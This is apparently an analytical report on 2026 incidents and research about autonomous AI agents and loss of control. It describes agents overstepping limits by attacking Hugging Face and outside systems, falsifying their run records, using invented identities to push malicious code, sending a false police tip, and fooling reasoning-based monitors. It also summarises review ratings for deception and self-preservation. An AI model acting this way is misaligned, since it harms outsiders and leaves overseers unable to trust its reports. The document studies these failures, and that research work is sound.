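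One of the newer agents, Gemini 3.1, had written a note to avoid some online discussions because the agents there were repeating themselves. When it later shortened its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Nobody had retrained the model or given it a new goal, but its summary had changed its reason for avoiding the discussions. A short test that starts with an empty memory would miss this kind of change.

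### How much these observations can establish

One observed success is enough to show that an agent can do something. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and it needed only one avoidable human intervention. That gives Apple early warning that it may receive large numbers of apps from agents. But observers can learn little from one success about how often the agent would succeed, and even less from one harmless run about rare disasters. If one deployment in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, someone who watched ten deployments would have a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe.

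Without a control group, it is also hard to know what caused a result. Anthropic changed Claudius's model, tools and instructions, and the shop's customers grew tired of asking for discounts, so we can't tell from phase two's profits how much the newer models helped. Anthropic could have learned more by giving the AI supervisor to the shop in only one city. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), call for realistic tests of agents together with long-term studies such as randomised trials, a combination that would suit live deployments.

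Observers may misjudge whether an agent acted alone. The owner of two agents in *Agents of Chaos* shut one down in a panic, believing the pair were stuck in an endless conversation, when a person had actually been prompting them every few messages. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend recording every human intervention and publishing the agents' records. They are sympathetic to this kind of research, and one of them, Tekofsky, reports on the AI Village.

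The most serious limitation of these trials as evidence about existential risk is that the agents were weak and had little power. The best-documented results come from models that newer ones have surpassed, and the worst outcomes were lost money, privacy breaches and annoyed strangers. Mistakes such as ordering too many gloves reveal almost nothing about whether a far more capable agent would try to escape human control. The lack of escape attempts is equally uninformative when an agent is managing a fridge and has nothing to gain by escaping.

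Defenders of field studies can reply that ordinary failures matter because they show how oversight lapses in practice. The agent that published the iPhone app gave Apple a fictional phone number, and the researchers noticed only when they read its records later. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, but one also set up a permanent background task that nobody had requested. None of this required an agent to hide anything, and people who miss what an agent does openly would probably miss more if it were trying to avoid detection.

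This is a good argument for studying oversight, but it doesn't show how often a company guarding a dangerous model would make the same mistakes. People watching a shop or a chat server have little reason to check every action, while a company with more at stake could watch much more closely. Kapoor and colleagues suggest adding an automated monitor that flags problems as they occur. The example of Claudius's supervisor is a reason not to use the same model as both agent and monitor. Future field studies could record how long each harmful action went unnoticed, and compare human reviewers with monitors built on different models. The results could help people design better oversight even if the agents studied were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

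## Tests in which agents acted on real systems

Anthropic and Andon Labs meant Claudius to deal with real people. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that agents far more capable than Claudius had acted against outsiders during tests that weren't supposed to affect any. All three organizations were measuring the hacking skills of existing models rather than building agents to study their autonomy. Testing existing models had seemed like the cheap and safe kind of research.

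### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a given weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent". OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because the given weakness offered no way in.

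METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and that some noticed signs of other agents in a system they all used. One of them set up a message board, where about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company whose researchers had argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. By the afternoon of July 11, the great majority of the agents then using the board were taking part.

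About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test was scored. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026), wrongly said that the agents intended to steal the answers. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held these flags back because they believed the scoring software would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

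Nobody had reported reward hacking on this scale before, and two details make it more worrying than the cheating METR had seen in single agents. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own runs. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained false passages, all of them small. Even small falsifications matter because investigators depend on those records to find out what an agent did.

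The investigation had several limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover similar incidents earlier in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The roughly 1,300 records were each so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

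METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting decisions. Readers can't locate this influence as they could a marked redaction, but it is more likely to have softened the report's tone than to have changed its counts.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber tests

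UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a test comparing two simulated computer networks. In each network, an agent had to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which its own model took such actions, so the 10 runs can be divided between that model and the others.

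| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this was because people were alert rather than because of any technical barrier.

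UK AISI's choices made this possible. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In a number of runs, it had also misconfigured the prompt, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the rules. It had no software set up to monitor the test as it ran. The behaviour began on July 25, but general security monitoring did not pick up unusual traffic until July 28. Staff stopped every run within an hour of that.

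Testing a model without its safeguards is reasonable because thieves and determined users may remove them too, but this is another test that requires making the agent riskier.

The 21% in the table is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave like this elsewhere. The faulty prompts probably raised it, though in some runs the agent went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

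### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and disclosed three incidents on July 30. It later found a fourth that the first search had missed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models had been told there was no connection. The agents in the UK AISI tests had permission to go online, whereas these models had false information about their environment. The table follows the fuller account Anthropic published in September.

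| Model | What it did | What it made of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into systems unrelated to the test | Decided that it was on a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
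| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth |

In July Anthropic had called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. When the researchers showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh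 copies of the model, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic doesn't regard either fault as new. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight.

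Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because they took its reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. In May, METR had judged that current models would find it very hard to defeat monitors that can read their reasoning, but Mythos 5 would have got past one without any apparent attempt to deceive it. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests, so the weakness lies more in trusting an agent's account of its situation than in monitoring itself.

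Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases, some on US government agency websites. For example, models sent forms they should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

One of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's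 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit this description well, because there was no restriction to work around. It looks more like a badly specified task given to a model that took no account of who would read the form.

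### Did the agents hack because people told them to?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell who co-wrote the Hugging Face paper), sees these cases as reward hacking, an old problem. People had built the agents to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or deliberately permissive settings. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She is more worried about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm.

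Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, told Stokel-Walker that the incidents deserve to be taken "extremely seriously". Agents from several developers repeatedly chose methods that their operators had not authorised. The developers stand to gain billions of dollars by preventing this but still haven't managed to, which suggests to him that the problem is hard to solve and not specific to one company's training. He added that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

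Mitchell and Hobbhahn are partly answering different questions, since Mitchell explains why the agents hacked at all and Hobbhahn addresses why they didn't stop at the limits of the exercise. Mitchell's explanation has a good deal of support, because every serious case that Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed came from a cyber test with safeguards off. Anthropic also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack.

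However, some of the evidence is hard to fit into her account. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a timeline of events at OpenAI in the weeks before the attack. Models in training had received unintentionally impossible tasks, and they coordinated to exploit weaknesses and cheat, although nobody had told them to hack anything. OpenAI noticed only when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their means of communication.

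Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later provided even more direct evidence on whether permissive settings explain the attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the UK AISI test as a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results. A hacking task explains why a model attacks its target, but not why it attacks people it has itself described as real and outside the task.

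Hobbhahn also takes the problem's appearance at several developers as evidence that it is hard to fix. But these companies train their models in similar ways and tested them on similar exercises, so the problem may come from a fault in a shared method that they could change. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built so that the only solution lay out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably helped.

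OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Even Claude's improvement is uncertain, because the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. They might have behaved better because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

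### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Headlines about these incidents often called the agents "rogue". TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* applied the term to the police tip as well. Mitchell objects that the word obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

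The word "rogue" fits most of the incidents quite well if it means that an agent acted outside what its operators allowed, without their knowledge. METR's term "rogue deployment" has roughly that meaning. But most readers will take "rogue" to mean that the agent had a purpose of its own, which was not true in any case that investigators have examined closely. The agents in those cases were trying to finish an exercise or improve a score. UK AISI's term "unsanctioned" is therefore the better choice.

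People have also used "escape" too loosely. Techdirt counts the UK AISI incident among cases of agents evading their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which tests run. But UK AISI had given its agents internet access, and it reports that none tried to break out. The mistake matters because an escape calls for a stronger sandbox, whereas UK AISI needed to give its agents less access.

Describing the incidents without the word "rogue" shouldn't make them sound like ordinary human error. The *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, a United Nations publication by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, points out that no human directed the individual steps of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the cases was a loss of control in the strict sense, though several would arguably count under the European Union's broader wording.

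### Harm and information together

Some critics of this research argue that a test of a capable agent is either dangerous or uninformative. The tests of 2026 were both dangerous and informative. The agents had real opportunities to do harm and took them, and investigators could learn a great deal from the results only because the agents were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The UN panel notes that stopping the agents' activity doesn't demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable agents. METR couldn't even establish why so many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, after which the attack on Hugging Face died down.

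Those harmed had not agreed to it, including Hugging Face, the owners of the 15 systems that installed malicious software, and the maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive. Before 2026, the case that autonomy research could cause accidents rested mostly on argument and on small episodes like GPT-4's messages to a TaskRabbit worker. Accidents are now a demonstrated risk of measuring agents, as well as of building them.

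Most of this harm was unnecessary, however. The testers wanted to know how well the models could hack, and they could have found that out on closed networks. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if its partner's tests had been isolated as intended. Later studies also produced much of the same information safely. To test GPT-6 Astra before its release, UK AISI used language models to simulate the entire exercise, so none of the agent's actions affected real systems. The agent still attacked out-of-bounds targets in the simulation.

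Mythos 5 and the newer Claude models attacked after stating that the setting was simulated. This is nearly the opposite of what the critics' argument predicts, which is that a capable agent will behave well when it recognises a fake opportunity. An agent that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to impress its testers, and if it believes nobody can get hurt, it has one less reason for restraint. Simulations can therefore still expose this kind of agent, but they would be much less useful against one that planned for what happens after the test.

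Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting a model's attack on people as important evidence of a fault even when the model treats those people as simulated. A sceptic could reply that such an attack is as harmless as shooting an opponent in a video game. The July incidents support the recommendation, because Mythos 5 generated the same excuse, that its targets were simulated, while attacking real systems.

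Simulations also reveal only the problems that arise in situations someone thought to simulate. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, and it added one to its tests after the incidents. The accidents therefore taught Anthropic something its planned research had missed, which is a fair argument for observing agents in realistic conditions. They are a weak argument for open internet access, because a closed network with a few convincing details and a task with no permitted solution would have revealed the same flaw.

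The incidents also show how long the evidence from a test can go unread. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August, while it was collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic had a complete record of the attack throughout that time, and released more capable models without knowing what it contained. Philadelphia's police heard about the false tip on October 7, nearly twelve weeks after Haiku 4.5 sent it, and called the delay "unacceptable".

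## What reviews and expert surveys conclude

The accidents of 2026 involved a few models in a few tests. Uuk and colleagues reviewed a broader set of research, grading 19 empirical studies on how much their methods could establish about loss of control. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that some studies point towards the danger but all of those have notable weaknesses. The phrase describes the strength of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

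### How the grading works

Uuk and colleagues used published accounts of how an AI system might escape human control to identify eight properties that would help it do so. They then assessed 19 studies that had tested for these properties. Some studies covered more than one property, so they made 25 assessments in total.

Three of the six authors scored every assessment on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the study measured what it meant to measure, for example whether a model really deceived someone or only repeated a familiar pattern. Content validity is whether the study covered all the important parts of the property. External validity, as before, is whether the result would hold outside the test. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. A simple rule then turned the three scores into a label:

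- If any score is "insufficient", the evidence is "speculative".
- Otherwise, two or three "reasonable" scores make the property "highly plausible" if the study found it, or "highly implausible" if the study found that models lacked it.
- Any other combination makes the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

A 2025 study by Mary Phuong and colleagues shows how this works. They tested models for situational awareness, which is a model's ability to know what it is and what circumstances it is in, and to use that knowledge. The models failed. The three raters scored the study like this:

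| Kind of validity | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Reasonable |
| Content | Caution | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| External | Caution | Caution | Caution | Caution |

Two of the results are "reasonable", so this study makes situational awareness "highly implausible". No other assessment received either of the "highly" labels, and this one would have been "weakly implausible" if Rater 1 had chosen "caution" for construct validity.

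Another rule combines the studies of each property. Two more studies counted against situational awareness, but two counted weakly in its favour. Such opposing evidence rules out a "highly" label for the property as a whole, so its final rating is "weakly implausible".

| Property | Assessments | Rating | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Researchers mostly told models to deceive or pushed them towards it |
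| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Models may have memorised test questions |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Most tasks were harmless and technical |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | The two studies point in opposite directions |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | The subjects were cooperative people in controlled settings |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | It appeared after special training or prompting |
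| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Researchers staged a crisis that invited it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may have been inconsistent or random |

The "speculative" rating for autonomous replication is the most misleading, because both studies were usable and the rating implies that they were too flawed to use. Pan and colleagues reported that agents could replicate, while RepliBench found that models lacked some of the skills they would need. Both results can be true, because an agent might copy itself where there are few obstacles and still fail an identity check at a cloud company. Neither study showed an agent sustaining itself against a realistic series of obstacles.

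### How far to trust the ratings

The raters agreed unanimously on 45 of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on another 29. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because they chose "caution" 79% of the time. Two raters agreed on about 73% of the scores on average, compared with about 64% if they had assigned the three labels at random with the same frequencies. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.24. Uuk and colleagues point out that nearly all the disagreements were by one step, and that a statistic designed for lopsided scores gives 0.67. Whichever statistic is used, the scores do little to separate good studies from mediocre ones, because most of them are "caution".

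The ratings depend partly on how strict the rater is. Six of the eight properties become speculative under strict scoring, while agency and strategic deception become highly plausible under generous scoring. Strategic deception has the most dependable rating because it is at least weakly plausible in every version. Situational awareness is the only property whose rating changes direction.

The raters weren't fully independent, because they could see AI-generated lists of each study's possible weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues also favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results, yet the raters still judged the evidence weak. All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so any bias would probably have made their verdict more alarming.

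### What the incidents of 2026 change

The studies tested models available by mid-2025, and the review doesn't cover the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents strengthen the case for some properties much more than others.

Reward hacking changes the most. In one of the two studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to tamper with their own reward in fewer than 1% of trials. It was unclear whether models would do such things under natural conditions. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face to learn how their test worked, which largely answers that question because no researcher had staged the opportunity.

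The evidence for deception is also stronger, since agents falsified parts of their records and used invented identities. But the incidents provide little evidence of self-preservation, because the agents investigators examined were trying to finish an exercise or improve a score.

The rating for situational awareness now looks out of date. In the EvalDetectBench experiments, models could often tell records of tests from records of real use. But this is only part of situational awareness, and a model that recognises other systems' tests can still misjudge its own situation. Claude Mythos 5 mistook real systems for a simulation while it was attacking them.

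A finding that models lack an ability is more likely to become outdated than a finding that they have it, because the next release may have the ability. Regulators who rely on such reviews should therefore recheck the "implausible" ratings most often.

Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face probably meets that definition, in which case loss of control has already happened and is no longer just plausible. But their assessment concerns systems that seek power and resist correction, which is much closer to the strict sense of the term. The possibility of such systems is about as uncertain as it was before the incidents.

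### Evidence that nobody can responsibly collect

Uuk and colleagues write that researchers who follow responsible practices may be unable to achieve high external validity when studying the most dangerous properties. This is the review's most important claim for the study of autonomous agents. The review does not argue for it at length, but the argument is easy to make.

Researchers would struggle to safely test whether an agent could spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove it, because a more convincing positive result would also do more harm. A fully realistic test would need real cloud companies, real identity checks and real people trying to shut the copies down, so if the agent succeeded, the researchers would have released it. They can simulate the companies and defenders instead, but then nobody knows whether the result would hold outside the simulation.

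This ceiling is much lower for some properties than for others. Researchers can study persuasion with volunteers and look for reward hacking in ordinary programming work. The ceiling matters most for replication and large-scale resistance to shutdown, because an agent that succeeded in a realistic test would already have caused the disaster.

No assessment got a "reasonable" score for external validity, but this is not the main reason the grades are low, because the rule requires only two "reasonable" scores out of three. Five of the assessments that found a dangerous property already had a "reasonable" score for construct validity and needed only better coverage of the property to become "highly plausible". Researchers could achieve that coverage in sealed environments. A "highly plausible" rating would then mean that researchers had measured the property carefully and thoroughly, but not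 that anyone had seen it in realistic conditions.

Studying agents early may never produce decisive evidence about the worst outcomes, unless the catastrophe itself occurs. This is a problem for the suggestion, sometimes made by supporters, that society should test agents first and decide on restrictions once the evidence is in. Companies and governments would have to settle in advance what weaker evidence is enough to make them act. For instance, a sealed test that shows an agent evading its monitors could justify better monitoring, although finding no evasion in the same test would not justify removing the monitors.

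The ceiling is also a reason to measure existing agents rather than build more autonomous ones. A more autonomous agent would be more like the systems people fear, but if responsible researchers have to keep it sealed in too, they gain less realism than they hoped for, and they have still created the agent.

Accidents can supply some of the missing realism, as they did in 2026. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring systems in use and reporting incidents, but they warn that people may be unable to detect or recover from the most severe ones. Research on those should therefore not rely on accidents.

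### Predicting what no one can safely observe

Researchers can't safely observe a real loss of control, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict it from smaller tests. They measure three factors in each model: misaligned motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They use 29 tasks to score 13 aspects of these factors, such as self-preservation and skill at cyberattacks, and multiply the three factor scores to get an overall score.

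Multiplying the scores makes sense if a disaster requires all three factors, but it can hide important differences. With invented scores, a model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion gets 0.064, and so does a model with 0.4 for each. The first model is safe only while the monitoring works, so its operators should worry more about a broken monitor.

To check their score, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in 20 scenarios, such as one agent undermining another or several agents cooperating to get around a restriction. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and another AI model monitoring it didn't detect this. The correlation between the models' overall scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but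 Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, so the score reflects more than capability.

The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 13 models, five of which are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and probably resemble each other. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.95. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation falls to 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation.

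More importantly, the tests predict failures in other simulations, where the scenario already gives the model a motive. This is useful because tests that take few resources to run could show which models need closer study. But the limit that Uuk and colleagues describe still applies, since nobody has shown that failures in these simulations predict failures in the real world.

### What the international panels conclude

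An annual scientific review of AI safety, chaired by Bengio and backed by 29 governments, found early in 2026 that the abilities an AI would need to undermine human control were growing but still too weak for it to succeed. In May, more than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers from 13 countries considered the same question in Singapore. They concluded that assessing the risk of losing control is still much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. They valued tests of component skills, such as replication and resistance to shutdown, because these replace pure speculation with measurements. But they stressed that such tests give early evidence about particular skills and don't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

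Both conclusions came before the July attack on Hugging Face. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reviewed that incident in September in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Like the earlier reviews, the report gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It makes no recommendations, but it describes practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. It also finds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

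The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is more dramatic. In it Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says that people could lose control of an AI that has the wrong goal, can pursue it, and works in an environment that lets it do so. He adds that these conditions were all met that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's obvious reading of the incident is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, but it also offers a graver one, that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

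The more serious reading is right if "goals of their own" means goals that nobody intended to give the agents. It doesn't follow that the agents had chosen a new final goal, since they were still trying to do well on a test.

These three bodies agree partly because they overlap. Bengio leads or co-leads two of them and helped steer the Singapore meeting. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Singapore conclusions, also advised Bengio on the annual review and co-authored the paper by Huang and colleagues. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviews would be, although each also drew on many people with different views.

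### Model or company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's approach. They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, left some of them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few limits, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. They think the panel shifts the blame from the company to the model, and that corporate liability law would justify action without appealing to disputed catastrophes. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of intentions, because a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and input.

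They are right that OpenAI was responsible, and their warning about written reasoning is useful, since researchers disagree about how faithfully it reflects what drives a model. But the environment can't be the whole explanation. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did. That comparison is based on the agents' actions, so it doesn't depend on their written reasoning.

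The choice between liability and research is also less stark than Tucker and colleagues make it. To find a company negligent, a court has to decide what reasonable care would have been. It can do this better if researchers have already shown how agents behave when a task has no permitted solution.

### Which research do experts put first?

None of these reviews evaluates whether studying agents is a better use of money and talent than other safety research. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed 53 specialists, who rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and by how much progress further work was likely to bring. Forecasting and testing for dangerous capabilities ranked near the top, ahead of more theoretical work, as did overseeing and monitoring agents built on language models.

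The Singapore meeting set similar priorities for loss of control, though it didn't rank areas against each other. Participants wanted tests that still work when a model recognises them, secure access for outside evaluators, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. They also supported using non-agentic AI as a guardrail for agents, which is close to Bengio's Scientist AI. These priorities did not include building more autonomous agents to study them.

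Both results support measuring and overseeing the agents that companies already have. They are good evidence that this work is a mainstream priority, and a funder who knows little about the field could reasonably start from such a list. But 53 people can't put 105 areas into a precise order, so small differences in rank mean very little. People also tend to think their own specialty matters, so the results depend on which specialists the organisers invite. A survey with more theorists might have ranked theory higher.

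Expert opinion provides the weakest evidence on whether the benefits of this research exceed the harm it does by speeding up AI or causing accidents, which is the question that divides its supporters and critics. Research can be important and tractable and still do more harm than good. Biologists could rate the study of enhanced viruses as both, for example, and that would not settle whether anyone should enhance a virus. A more useful survey would separate measuring existing agents from building more autonomous ones, and have respondents estimate how much each would speed up AI and how much it would improve safety. Respondents could also say what test result would make them want the work to stop.

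## Whether findings have changed what companies and governments do

Research on how agents behave, however highly experts rank it, lowers the risk only if a company guards a model better, trains it differently or holds it back as a result, or if a government makes the company do so. Companies had made some such changes before the incidents of summer 2026, but the strictest rules about testing came afterwards. Most of the laws that politicians proposed in response to the incidents have not yet passed.

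### How a threshold should work, and how one did

A company safety framework puts Barnes's idea of advance promises into practice. The company names a level of ability it considers dangerous and the safeguards a model at that level would need. It tests each new model, and if one reaches that level, it adds the safeguards or delays the model. Because tests are imprecise and models improve between them, a company may also set an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level.

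In one well-documented case, unrelated to autonomy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, and called the measures precautionary. Anthropic's safety framework changed how it released the model but did not prevent the release.

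Another of Anthropic's thresholds is more closely related to autonomy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in a private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

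A yes-or-no threshold works badly for such a number. For example, if an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%, so "not yet" would be only slightly more likely to be right than "yes".

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, judged with uncertainty that this model had not met it. Zinner points out that this judgement is consistent with the filing.

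But a threshold for a company's rate of progress is a weaker trigger than one for a single model, because crossing it doesn't make clear which model to delay. The company would instead have to limit how it uses AI in its own research. Anthropic announced a limit of that kind 20 days later.

Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. ARC Evals withheld its transcripts in 2023 for a similar reason, but in METR's assessment the company being assessed chose what to remove.

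A worrying result may have no visible effect on a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the model made unsanctioned attacks in simulations, though the company may have added safeguards because of them.

### What Anthropic changed before the accidents

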